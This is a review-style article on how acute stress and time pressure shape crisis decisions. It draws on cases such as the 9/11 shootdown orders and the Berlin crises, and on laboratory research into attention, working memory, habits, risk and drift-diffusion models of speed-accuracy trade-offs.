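# Effects of acute stress and time pressure on crisis decision-making

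## What crisis, acute stress and time pressure mean

Crisis decision-making is how leaders choose when something they value is in danger and they have little time. Most research on it has focused on the influence of acute stress and time pressure. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a perceived threat. Time pressure is having less time than a decision needs, or believing so. Political scientists took up the subject during the Cold War, when a bad choice in a superpower confrontation could have led to nuclear war, and they borrowed heavily from laboratory psychology. They usually claim that stress and time pressure narrow leaders' attention, make them think less far ahead and reduce the number of alternatives they consider. That may well be right, but the claim combines several causes and several effects.

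Crisis, acute stress and time pressure are hard to separate, as a decision on 11 September 2001 shows. Hijackers had already flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and Vice President Dick Cheney was in an underground shelter at the White House. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told him that another aircraft, presumably hijacked, was 80 miles away, and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it in what his chief of staff described as about the time a batter takes to decide to swing. A few minutes later the aide returned, said the aircraft was 60 miles away, and asked again. Cheney gave the same answer. Joshua Bolten, the White House deputy chief of staff, then suggested that Cheney call the President to confirm the order, and Cheney did.

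The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the Secret Service was relying on a projection of the flight's path and did not know the plane was down. Around 10:30, the shelter received a report of another hijacked aircraft, five to ten miles away. Believing they had a minute or two, the people in the shelter passed on a second authorisation to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Nobody fired, partly because officers at the regional air defence centre were unsure what the order meant and did not pass it to their pilots.

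We cannot tell from the Commission's account whether stress caused these decisions, because it contains no measure of how anyone in the room felt. A calm person with the same false reports might have given the same orders. Stress, time pressure and bad information need separate terms because the role of each has to be judged separately in each case.

### Two definitions of crisis

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the political scientist Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time before events change the choice they face, and takes them by surprise. He hypothesized that these three traits together produce a different kind of decision process than any one or two of them do.

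Surprise belongs in the definition of a crisis because it affects whether anyone has a plan. Hermann counted the North Korean attack of June 1950 as a crisis for Washington. President Truman first met his advisers about it on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday. The Berlin blockade of 1948 was also threatening and urgent, but the Soviet Union had been restricting traffic to the city since January, and the American commander, General Clay, had proposed an airlift by early April. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for an airlift to start the next day. Hermann called this kind of anticipated situation "reflexive" and expected decision-makers to act faster than in a true crisis and give less thought to major alternatives.

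Michael Brecher offered a rival definition in a 1979 article, reprinted in Arjen Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). For Brecher, a state is in crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time for response and a high probability of military hostilities. His definition does not require surprise. Brecher argued that the Soviet moves in Berlin in 1961 and Egypt's closing of the Straits of Tiran in 1967 did not surprise the American and Israeli governments, yet both produced stress and changed how those governments made decisions. Hermann came to agree that surprise is not necessary. Brecher's definition does not require the response time to be short, either. The Berlin crisis lasted three months and the Israeli one three weeks, and in his view what mattered was that leaders knew they could not put off an answer indefinitely.

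The condition about war is Brecher's main addition, and it is imprecise. He set the working threshold at even odds or better, but allowed that a jump from 10 to 30 per cent might matter just as much to leaders. The International Crisis Behavior Project, the long-running data collection that uses this approach, later settled on a "heightened" probability. The condition also excludes many cases. *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) found 86 cases between 1918 and 2015 in which a government saw a threat and a finite time to respond but no heightened risk of fighting. In one of them, in 1950, Bulgaria decreed the deportation of its Turkish residents within three months, and Turkey faced a sudden influx of refugees. Hermann's definition might include that case if the decree came as a surprise and if three months counts as short, which is arguable. It would more easily include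 a banking panic or a reactor accident, which Brecher's definition excludes.

Hermann's definition excludes slow or expected confrontations, while Brecher's excludes emergencies that don't involve war. Both include threat and limited time, which is enough for most comparisons with laboratory studies. The difference still matters when reading the statistics. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* (2025) covers 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors (states that perceived themselves to be in crisis) from 1918 to 2021. Because its definition requires only finite time, decision-makers in these cases may have had much longer than the minutes Cheney had.

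Both definitions also depend on perception. An earlier version of the same data, running to 1994, includes 109 one-sided crises, in which one government believed it was in a crisis because of something an adversary had said or done, but the adversary did not believe it was in one itself.

### Stressor, stress response and time pressure

This applies to individuals as well as governments. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the Stanford political scientist Alexander George (1986) objected to calling an event "a stressful situation" because the phrase confuses the event with its effect on a person. George argued that threat depends on how a person judges what the event means for his or her values. Strictly, an event is a stressor only for someone who reacts to it, but researchers use the word for any event that usually causes stress.

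Each of the three can occur without the others. The hijacking of United 93 was a grave crisis, but it could not alarm the commanders of North American air defence while it was under way, because they learned of it only after the plane had crashed. In the reverse case, the medical helicopter may have alarmed people in the shelter, but no attacker was involved. People can also become stressed by watching someone else under stress. *Witnessing their mother's acute and prolonged stress affects executive functioning in children* reports that children who watched their mothers go through a laboratory stress test showed bodily and felt stress more often than a control group did.

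Stress without a deadline is common after a defeat. The British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse when the Suez invasion of 1956 failed, long after the decision to invade. People also often face deadlines without much stress, as when two friends play speed chess. They have far less time than they need to analyse the positions properly, but neither feels that anything important is at risk.

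Brecher described time pressure as the relation between the time available and the time the problem needs. A government with 48 hours to act is under little time pressure if it can resolve the problem in 24, but under a great deal if it needs 96. Leaders can misjudge either quantity, so they can feel time pressure even when they have enough time.

In real crises, threats and deadlines tend to occur together, so a historian who finds that a cabinet considered only two options cannot easily tell whether the threat or the deadline was responsible. Experimenters can impose one without the other, which is the best reason to run experiments.

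### From situation to choice

George described the process as a chain that begins with a situation, such as a report of foreign troops crossing a border. A leader sees in it a threat to something he values, which may be the country's security, his own standing or his party's prospects, and this arouses anxiety or fear. He then copes with the feeling in some way. George emphasized this step most because he held that anxiety does not affect decisions directly. The way the leader copes affects what information he and his staff search for, how they diagnose the situation and how they weigh the options before making a choice.

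Coping can be defensive, as when a person denies or blames, or constructive, and the first may give way to the second. When China entered the Korean War, Truman first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with it. George thought an initial defensive reaction could be useful because it gives a badly shaken person a chance to recover. But recovery takes time, and a sudden crisis may leave none, so in George's scheme time pressure can cut off recovery as well as analysis.

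Evidence that a leader was frightened does not prove that he decided badly, because the fear may have made him pay closer attention. A bad decision process does not prove stress either, because rivalry between government departments can produce the same malfunctions, as George noted.

He nevertheless drew up a list of what acute stress does to complex decisions, in four groups:

- Attention and perception suffer. People overlook important features of the situation and conflicts among their own values, see fewer alternatives, and fall back on solutions that worked before.
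- Thinking becomes more rigid. People improvise less, resist information that challenges their beliefs, rely more on stereotypes, and end the search early because they cannot bear ambiguity.
- Perspective shortens and narrows, with less thought for later consequences and for side effects.
- The burden shifts to the opponent. Leaders come to believe that their own options are few and that the other side still has it in its power to prevent disaster.

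These effects are better read as hypotheses, although George presented them as already known. He did not estimate how large or how common any of them is, and his historical support for many of them came from a single case, Ole Holsti's study of the origins of the First World War. Some of the four groups are also easier to test than others. An experimenter can count the alternatives a person looks at, or offer a choice between a small reward today and a larger one next month. Beliefs about an opponent's freedom of action are much harder to reproduce with volunteers in a laboratory. Some of these beliefs may also be correct. A government that says it has two options left is sometimes right, because circumstances, rather than its perception of them, have narrowed its choices.

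### The inverted U

In the standard account, performance follows an upside-down U, improving as stress rises from a low level and then falling once stress passes a certain point. George accepted this as the general finding but gave four reasons why it is of limited practical use. The shape of the curve differs between people. The turning point differs between tasks for the same person, and even on the same task it shifts with the circumstances of the day. The curve also changes depending on whether the person works in a group and what sort of group it is. Predicting whether stress will help or harm a given president's thinking on a given night would require knowing all four, which nobody does.

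The curve's history gives further grounds for caution. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) studied how the strength of a stimulus affected the speed at which dancing mice learned. Strong stimulation hurt learning on hard tasks but not on easy ones. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, the psychologist Donald Hebb's influential drawing of the 1950s left out difficulty and showed a single hump for all tasks, and that is the version most people know. The omission is serious for crisis decisions because leaders and their staffs must both carry out drilled procedures and invent ways out of confrontations under stress, and the original finding gives no reason to expect the same curve for both.

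A worse problem is that the inverted U can fit almost any result. *Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance* describes police officers in simulated encounters with people in a mental health crisis. Officers who made a lethal error had lower heart rates, and the suggested explanation is that they had not reached the optimal level of arousal. That may be right, but if their heart rates had been higher, the same curve would have explained the errors equally well by placing the officers past the peak. The curve can't predict outcomes unless the turning point is located beforehand. In *Crisis Management*, a review of more than a hundred studies for the Pentagon's research agency, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) put the location of that point first among the important questions that research had not settled.

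### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what psychologists know about acute stress comes from a few standard procedures. In the Trier Social Stress Test, a volunteer prepares a short speech, then delivers it and does mental arithmetic aloud in front of a panel of evaluators who give no encouragement. In the cold pressor test, the volunteer holds a hand in ice-cold water for up to a few minutes. Both reliably raise bodily signs of stress in most people. Because experimenters randomly choose who undergoes the procedure, they can attribute a difference in later performance to it.

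It is hard to generalise from experimental volunteers to heads of government. George, drawing on earlier work with Holsti, pointed out that the subjects are mostly students, that few experiments involve intellectual work as complicated as policy, and that many isolate the subject from the advisers and organisations that support and constrain a real leader. Some newer studies partly address these objections. Guo, in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, used a group version of the Trier test and had pairs of people cooperate afterwards. Akan, Yildirim and Wolf (2025), in *The Reassuring Absence of Acute Stress Effects on IQ Test Performance*, gave forty men an intelligence test, a fuller intellectual task than most, and found no effect of stress. *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots* studied people whose job includes emergencies, and found that stress did not impair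 their working memory and improved it somewhat at moderate load. None of these studies reproduces the responsibility for a war or the exhaustion of a second week without proper sleep.

Realistic simulations close part of the gap between laboratory experiments and real crises. Police officers facing an actor, or officials playing out an invented confrontation, do work that resembles their own, and researchers can still record their behavior and sometimes their heart rates. But the participants know that nobody will die, and heads of government seldom take part. The designers also decide in advance what the threat is and roughly what options exist, although working those things out is a large part of handling a real crisis.

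Archives of real crises cover actual decision-makers facing real stakes, but they provide no control group or measure of stress. George noted that moderate stress could not easily be distinguished from acute stress in case studies of crisis decisions. This matters because, on the inverted-U account, moderate stress helps and acute stress harms. Investigators infer stress from memoirs, diaries and colleagues' recollections, all produced by people with reputations to protect. Even basic facts can be hard to establish. Cheney told the 9/11 Commission that he had called the President to discuss shootdown authority soon after reaching the shelter's conference room, and the President remembered such a conversation. The Commission found no document that recorded the call, and two people taking notes nearby, one of them in the next seat, had not written it down.

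## How acute stress changes attention and working memory

The body reacts to a threat at two speeds. *Learning and memory under stress* reports that within seconds, nerve signals make the adrenal glands release adrenaline and noradrenaline into the blood, and a cluster of cells in the brainstem releases noradrenaline into the brain. The heart speeds up and the palms sweat. Cortisol, a hormone that frees the body's stores of energy, takes longer because its release depends on a chain of hormonal signals from the brain to the adrenal glands. It peaks roughly 20 to 40 minutes after the stressor begins. For that reason, Mulay, Doehring and colleagues (2025) kept the whole experiment in *Making decisions immediately post-stress* to about 20 minutes.

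Someone who takes a test five minutes after a stressor begins has a lot of noradrenaline in the brain and little extra cortisol. Forty minutes after a brief stressor, the same person's pulse may be back to normal while cortisol is still high. Two laboratories that use the same stressor and the same test can therefore get opposite but valid results if they test people at different times.

### What the hormones do to the prefrontal cortex

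Both reactions affect the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that people rely on to plan, restrain impulses and hold information in mind while using it (working memory). *Loss of Prefrontal Cortical Higher Cognition with Uncontrollable Stress* (Datta and Arnsten, 2019) describes the mechanism. Neurons in this area hold on to information by exciting one another after the original sight or sound has gone. Moderate noradrenaline strengthens this activity through alpha-2A receptors. Under stress, noradrenaline rises enough to activate less sensitive alpha-1 receptors. Together with high dopamine, this opens channels that let potassium out of the neurons, which weakens the connections between them and makes them fire less. The same chemicals strengthen the amygdala, involved in emotional reactions, and the striatum, involved in habits. Cortisol adds to the effect by blocking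 one of the routes by which the brain clears noradrenaline and dopamine.

Most of the evidence for this mechanism comes from animals. *Key Roles of CACNA1C/Cav1.2 and CALB1/Calbindin in Prefrontal Neurons* describes a recent experiment in which six macaques did worse on a working memory task after receiving a drug that produces mild stress, but did better again if they had first received a drug that blocks one step in the mechanism. Results in humans have been less supportive. *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance* did not find that noradrenergic stimulation affected performance, and notes that the most compelling evidence for a link comes from animal studies.

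Human studies of timing also conflict. In *Time course of the physiological stress response to an acute stressor*, people who showed a strong fast response had better working memory for simple word lists immediately after the stressor. Long-term memory got worse 25 minutes after the stressor began, when cortisol peaked, but only in people whose cortisol had risen. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress* found no change in working memory either immediately after the stressor or 35 minutes later, even though cortisol rose. There are good reasons to expect timing to matter, but the studies don't agree enough on when the effects occur to predict the state of a president's working memory 15 minutes after a missile warning.

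Datta and Arnsten report that even a mild stressor releases dopamine in an animal's prefrontal cortex if the animal cannot control it, but a stressor it can control does not. A head of government can give orders, unlike a volunteer facing a silent panel, but may have no control over what the adversary does next. Crises can also last much longer than these experiments, which cover an hour or two. The Berlin crisis of 1961 lasted three months. In rats, prolonged stress makes prefrontal neurons lose some of their connections, which grow back after a long rest, at least in young animals. This process differs from the one this section describes, and results from a single afternoon in a laboratory may be a poor guide to it.

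### Easterbrook's account of narrowing

The best-known theory of how stress affects attention comes from the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook, who argued in 1959, from a review of earlier experiments, that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses at one time. In his account, people drop peripheral cues before central ones. They perform better while the cues they drop are irrelevant, because there is less to distract them, but worse once they start dropping cues the task needs. This happens sooner on tasks that depend on many cues, which would explain why Yerkes and Dodson's mice could tolerate strong stimulation on easy problems but not on hard ones.

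An officer on a warship might have to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. When calm, the officer follows the aircraft's speed, course and altitude and checks them against the timetable of civil flights, but also overhears an unrelated radio channel and watches a fishing boat. Under mild stress the officer stops noticing the radio and the boat, and the judgement improves. With more stress the officer stops checking the timetable, and then the altitude. The officer is then judging only that a fast object is heading for the ship, which fits a climbing airliner on a scheduled route as well as it fits an attacker.

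The example assumes that the timetable is less central than the speed, but it isn't obvious who decides that. In an experiment, the researcher decides by telling volunteers which task counts and putting something else at the edge of the screen. Nobody does this in a crisis. Narrowing would be fairly safe if the person's goal determined what was central, since an officer who wanted to identify the aircraft would keep attending to whatever identified it best, but the biology suggests that goals guide attention less as stress increases. *Prefrontal modulation of anxiety through a lens of noradrenergic signaling* describes a shift from deliberate control of attention to control by whatever is most striking, and a timetable is not striking.

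Eye movements provide some evidence for this. In *The impacts of acute stress on visual attention and memory*, 28 people went through a stress procedure and then watched security footage of an armed robbery in a shop. They looked longer at relevant, threatening elements of the scene than 30 unstressed people did. In a robbery the gun is both the most striking thing in view and one of the most important, so we can't tell from this study which quality attracted their eyes, and the cases that matter most are those where something has only one of these qualities.

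Like the inverted U, Easterbrook's account can explain any result unless someone says in advance which cues are central.

### The 2016 meta-analysis

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the abilities people use to direct their own thinking. The analysis covered working memory, cognitive flexibility (switching to a new rule when the old one stops working) and two kinds of inhibition (holding back an automatic action and ignoring distracting information).

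The effects below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that stressed people did worse than controls.

| Ability | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Inhibition, all tasks | −0.08 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Holding back an action | +0.30 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| Ignoring distraction | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |

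These effects are modest. The average stressed person would score at about the 42nd percentile of an unstressed group on working memory and about the 38th on flexibility. The flexibility estimate is based on only six studies with 280 people, and the confidence interval for the effect nearly reaches zero.

Effects varied considerably around these averages. Stress reduced working memory by 0.30 on tasks that put a high load on it, but by only 0.05 on the rest, which was too little to distinguish from zero. This roughly matches the results for the pilots whose working memory improved somewhat at moderate load. The impairment was greater with more severe stressors and in studies that Shields and colleagues classed as better controlled, which, for example, excluded smokers and people on medication and did not tire participants with other tests beforehand. For a demanding task in a very well-controlled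 study, they estimated an effect of about −0.52. Comparing several options in a serious confrontation probably also puts a high load on a leader's working memory, although the analysis included no task like it.

Stress also seemed to impair working memory more in samples with more men. That difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for study quality, because researchers had often recruited only men for their most careful studies to avoid variation from sex hormones.

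In an earlier meta-analysis of people given cortisol as a drug, working memory got worse within the first hour and better slightly after it. Shields and colleagues expected stress to follow the same course, but the harm from stress grew with the delay between the stressor and the test. The size of a person's cortisol response did not predict the harm. Cortisol given as a drug also did not reproduce the effects of stress on flexibility or distraction, even though common doses raise cortisol several times more than a stressor does. Cortisol therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Shields and colleagues suggest that stress also triggers inflammation, which impairs working memory and peaks later than cortisol. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

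The result on distraction is hard to reconcile with Easterbrook's theory. If stress makes people drop peripheral cues, they should get better at ignoring irrelevant information, but on average they got worse. One possible explanation that would save the theory is that stress helps people focus on the stressor itself, and the distractors in these tasks were unrelated to it. Another is that stress draws attention to whatever stands out, as good laboratory distractors do. In either case, "stress narrows attention" is too simple, because a stressed person may miss an inconspicuous but important cue and still be unable to ignore a conspicuous, useless one.

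A more recent experiment raises the same doubt. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, gave 42 people, mostly students, a series of puzzles on two different days, once after the Trier Social Stress Test and once after a harmless imitation of it. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and values. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether some combination of items reached a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Each puzzle had a correct answer that did not depend on personal preference. Among people whose cortisol responded, accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the size of the cortisol rise. Nearly all of this difference came from puzzles on which they used the full 40 seconds, where accuracy was 4.5 points lower. On the other puzzles, the difference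 was too small to distinguish from zero.

Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at slightly more items when stressed than on the calm day, and looked at each one for less time. These differences were concentrated in puzzles where participants ran out of time. Doroc and colleagues call this finding tentative. They had usable eye data from only 30 people, and the difference in viewing time did not hold in a stricter analysis. Still, broader and shallower attention is the opposite of what Easterbrook's theory predicts.

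### What police officers look at

Police officers deciding whether to shoot have a more realistic task than students solving puzzles, and researchers can record where the officers look. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies, eight of which examined stress. Three Dutch studies used a "shootback cannon" that fired plastic pellets at the officer's legs, and in another Dutch study opponents returned fire. An American team staged an attack by an armed man, and officers' heart rates rose from about 86 beats a minute to 181. Another American study used virtual reality and measured stress by changes in pupil size.

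The results are mixed. In an early Dutch study of seven officers, the cannon raised the number of blinks from about one per trial to three, and the share of time with eyes closed from 0.65 to 2.63 per cent. Officers also turned their backs to the opponent more often while reloading. They lost information simply because they were not looking, which has little to do with choosing between central and peripheral cues.

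A larger Dutch study, of 36 officers, is more informative. The threat of pellets raised the rate at which officers shot unarmed suspects from 11.8 to 18.3 per cent, an increase of about half (Li and Cui's "nearly doubling" overstates it). But eye-tracking showed that officers found the relevant places as quickly as they did without the threat, and looked at them for about as long. Mistaken shots were faster than correct ones, at about 380 milliseconds against 461. The researchers concluded that under threat officers expected a gun and began to shoot before they had confirmed one. In a follow-up with a similar rise in errors, three weeks of training did not reduce the effect of threat.

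If that is right, stress can cause a serious error without narrowing gaze, perhaps by changing what people expect to see. Eye-tracking can't fully settle the matter, because an officer may have looked straight at the suspect's hands without taking in what was there. The finding also seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which stressed people were better at holding back an action. The most likely reason is that the laboratory tasks give a clear signal to stop, whereas the officers had to work out for themselves that the object was a telephone.

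Training seems to affect which cues an officer treats as central. In a German comparison, members of tactical units spent 17.7 seconds looking at suspects' hands and hips and 2.6 seconds looking at faces. Two groups of patrol officers spent 12.5 and 9.9 seconds on hands and hips, and around eight seconds on faces. Faces attract most people's attention, even though the weapon is in the hand. In the staged attack, 72 per cent of the officers with efficient eye movements had tactical training, against 53 per cent of the rest. Years of service made no clear difference. Heart rate increased by similar amounts in both groups, so the officers with efficient eye movements were not simply calmer.

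In the study with return fire, arrest-team officers shot as accurately under fire as without it, and Li and Cui take this as a sign that experience protects performance from stress. But the team's reported anxiety barely rose under fire, from 1.88 to 1.99, while ordinary officers' anxiety rose from 3.07 to 4.65. The arrest team may have performed well because return fire did not stress them, in which case the study provides little evidence of how they would perform under stress. Experience might also protect heads of government, but few of them have had much practice with nuclear crises.

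### Habits under stress

If stress impairs the prefrontal cortex and makes the striatum more active, stressed people should rely more on habit. This would give a biological basis to George's claim that leaders under stress return to solutions that worked before. The main evidence in humans came from two experiments by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf in 2009 and 2010.

Volunteers learned that choosing one symbol on a screen usually brought a sip of chocolate milk and that choosing another usually brought orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they could eat no more, and went back to the symbols, which no longer delivered either drink. People acting with a goal in mind should lose interest in the symbol for the flavor they are sick of, while people acting from habit should keep choosing it. The unstressed volunteers lost interest in that symbol, but the stressed volunteers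 kept choosing it.

In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments with larger groups, using materials and advice from the original laboratory. The stress procedure raised blood pressure and cortisol, and the volunteers learned the symbols, but stressed and unstressed people then behaved alike. The replication failed, but it does not clearly refute the original finding, because the unstressed people did not behave in a goal-directed way either, which left no goal-directed behaviour for stress to reduce.

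The food may have been the problem. In the first replication, volunteers who had eaten their fill of one food also lost interest in the drink that matched the other, so they had little reason to prefer either symbol. In the second, the drinks did differ in appeal, but volunteers' choices still did not reflect this. *The evaluation of devaluation*, a 2026 paper, argues that this kind of failure can make deliberate behaviour look like habit, because a person who still wants the food, perhaps for later, has good reason to keep choosing it. To avoid this, the study replaced food with money and made one choice lead to a loss. There may also be a deeper difficulty, as *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people experimentally.

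Other experiments have found the shift to habit under stress only in some people, such as those with poor working memory or a strong cortisol response. The idea remains plausible, though the evidence for it is better in animals than in humans. Even a solid result would not establish George's claim, because choosing a symbol without thinking about the drink is very different from deciding that a new crisis resembles Munich, which takes memory, comparison and argument.

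### When stressed people decide better

Some experiments find that stress improves decisions. Shields and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that Shields ran with a different team. People who had just been through a social stress test scored higher on an index of decision-making competence than people who had not. The index measures, among other things, whether someone gives the same answer when a problem is worded differently, and whether they can abandon a course of action after spending money on it. These are close to skills needed in a crisis. This was a single experiment, and its written problems included all the relevant information, but it does show that the direction of stress's effect depends on the task.

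Other results also conflict. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* reports no effect, while *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* found that stress impaired decisions under uncertainty, and that people who were anxious by temperament may have coped better with it. Credible experiments have variously found that stress helps, harms or does nothing.

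### Risk

Evidence is mixed on the common worry that frightened leaders take more risks. A meta-analysis by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) found that stress made people take more risks. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, the effect was significant only in tasks where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy.

Mulay and colleagues found the opposite, that people gambled slightly less after stress. Forty young adults did mental arithmetic in a brain scanner, with a time limit always shorter than their own average and a display of how badly they were doing. Straight afterwards they made 84 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with the same average value and a 50, 25 or 10 per cent chance of paying out. They did the same after an easier version of the arithmetic. They gambled on 37.1 per cent of choices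 after the stressful version and 40.9 per cent after the easy one. Because the stressor included a tight deadline, the study cannot separate the effects of stress and time pressure.

Timing might reconcile the two results. Mulay and colleagues point to an earlier study in which people took fewer risks between 5 and 18 minutes after a stressor began, and more once cortisol had peaked. Their own participants had finished before the peak. If this holds up, a leader might be cautious in the first 15 minutes of a crisis and bolder by the end of the first hour, but the evidence so far comes from very few studies.

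The tasks also differ in whether one option is better on average, which may matter more. In the scanner, neither was, so people lost nothing on average by preferring the certain sum. Many of the experiments that find more risk-taking use games in which people have to learn through experience that the tempting option loses money. In the most familiar, the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money overall. In *Performance Under Stress*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2018) tracked players' eye movements during this task. Stressed players looked at the bad decks for longer, took longer to realise that they were bad and were slower to avoid them. Their card choices were riskier, but they may have simply not learned what the risks were, rather than been more willing to take them.

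Brain scans showed that part of the prefrontal cortex was less active after stress while people were choosing, yet they chose more cautiously, not more recklessly. Mulay and colleagues suggest that they took the certain sum because it required less thought. The same explanation could fit the puzzles with weights and values, where stressed people who ran out of time answered "no" more often, perhaps because "no" is the easy answer when they haven't found a solution. On this reading, stress pushes people towards whichever option takes the least thought. In some crises that would be waiting, and in others it would be carrying out an existing attack plan.

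## What a deadline does to a choice

A deadline can push people towards an easy answer even when they are not afraid, as in speed chess. Psychologists understand this effect best for the simplest kind of decision, in which a person chooses between two given answers, one of which is right.

### The drift-diffusion model

Suppose a radar operator has to report whether a faint contact is an aircraft or a flock of birds. Each sweep provides a little evidence, some of it misleading. The operator keeps a running total, which goes up when a sweep looks like an aircraft and down when it looks like birds, and reports as soon as the total is a set distance from zero in either direction. That distance is the decision threshold. If the contact is an aircraft, the total drifts upwards on average, but noise sometimes pushes it to the lower threshold first, and the operator reports birds.

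A low threshold saves time, but a short run of misleading sweeps is enough to cause a mistake. A high threshold makes the operator wait longer, which gives misleading sweeps more time to cancel out. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

*The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) traces the model to a statistical test that George Barnard and Abraham Wald developed independently in the 1940s. Among all methods with a given error rate, the test needs the fewest observations on average. The model also describes how people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, including the few answers that take much longer than the rest. In monkeys doing this task, certain neurons fire faster and faster until they reach a fixed level, and the moment they reach it predicts the response.

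In symbols, evidence builds up at an average rate v. The total starts at zero, so the person does not lean towards either answer beforehand, and the decision ends when the total reaches +a (the right answer) or −a (the wrong one). If noise adds a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016) gives more general versions of both formulas that allow for an initial lean toward one option. The table shows some results in arbitrary units of time.

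| Rate of evidence (v) | Threshold (a) | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean time by more than two-thirds and reduces accuracy from 88 to 73 per cent. As the threshold rises, each gain in accuracy takes more time. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and about half a unit of time, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 10 points and takes more than one additional unit.

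The last row helps distinguish haste from impaired thinking. Halving the rate of evidence reduces accuracy as much as halving the threshold, but it makes the person slower, whereas a lower threshold makes them faster. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, accuracy fell mainly on puzzles where people used all their time. That looks more like weaker evidence than a lower threshold, although solving a puzzle is not much like watching dots.

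### When haste is sensible

A low threshold can be the right choice. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) models someone who faces a series of problems and wants as many correct answers as possible per unit of time. A higher threshold improves accuracy but leaves time for fewer problems, so the best threshold is neither very low nor very high. With v = 1 and a wait of one time unit between problems, the best threshold is about 0.4, and the person is wrong almost a third of the time. With a wait of ten units, it is about 1.45, which gives 95 per cent accuracy.

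This suits a clerk sorting parcels better than a president considering a missile launch, because the president can't make up for a mistake by reaching the next decision sooner. If an error would be catastrophic and a short delay would not, the threshold should be high, though the deadline may not allow it.

A fixed deadline does further harm by removing the choice of when to stop. Suppose the person must answer at exactly time 0.76, based on whether the total is above or below zero. The model then gives 81 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for someone who takes the same time on average but stops at a threshold. Someone who is free to stop can spend less time on clear cases and more on doubtful ones. The fixed deadline would have to be at 1.39, nearly twice as late, to reach 88 per cent. Planners who allow enough time for the average decision may therefore allow too little for the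 hard ones.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that evidence points the right way on average. When evidence is systematically wrong, v is negative and a higher threshold lowers accuracy. With v = −1, accuracy is 27 per cent at a threshold of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a threshold of 1. In the White House shelter, the second report about United 93 must have seemed to confirm the first, but both probably came from the same mistaken projection. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to consult a different source.

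The model also assumes that the situation does not change while the person thinks. But an adversary may act in the meantime, and waiting may eliminate one of the options.

The model's most serious omission is the search for new options. It starts with two answers and cannot produce a third. In Berlin in 1948, someone who saw only a choice between leaving the city and forcing the road open could have weighed the two carefully and still missed the airlift. A deadline might do most of its damage during this search, before anyone starts to weigh evidence, and the formulas would not capture it. The damage should be smaller for experts who recognise a good option at once.

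### Working faster, filtering and switching rules

Most real choices involve several options that differ in several ways. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson, who studied such choices from the 1980s, described three adjustments that people make when time is short. They spend less time on each piece of information, filter out all but what seems most important, and switch to a simpler rule for combining what they have seen. People seem to speed up first and change the rule only when speeding up and filtering are not enough.

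Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, explain the main difference between compensatory and non-compensatory decision rules. Under a compensatory rule, an option's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, so the person has to weigh all the considerations together. A non-compensatory rule doesn't allow this trade-off. For example, the person might choose whichever option is best on the most important consideration and look at the next one only if there is a tie.

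An embassy might have four possible evacuation routes and six facts to consider about each, such as the risk of attack, the distance and the state of the road. At five seconds per fact, an official needs two minutes to go through all 24. An official who has 40 seconds and goes through the routes one by one has time for all six facts about the first route and two about the second, but none about the other two. Working twice as fast would still leave eight facts unread.

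With the same 40 seconds, the official could compare all four routes on the risk of attack and then on distance. This simple rule should work better than the unfinished thorough one if the risk of attack matters much more than anything else. But it could fail badly if the safest route crosses a bridge that can't carry the buses. With the full two minutes, the thorough rule would be the better choice because the official would have time to discover the problem with the bridge.

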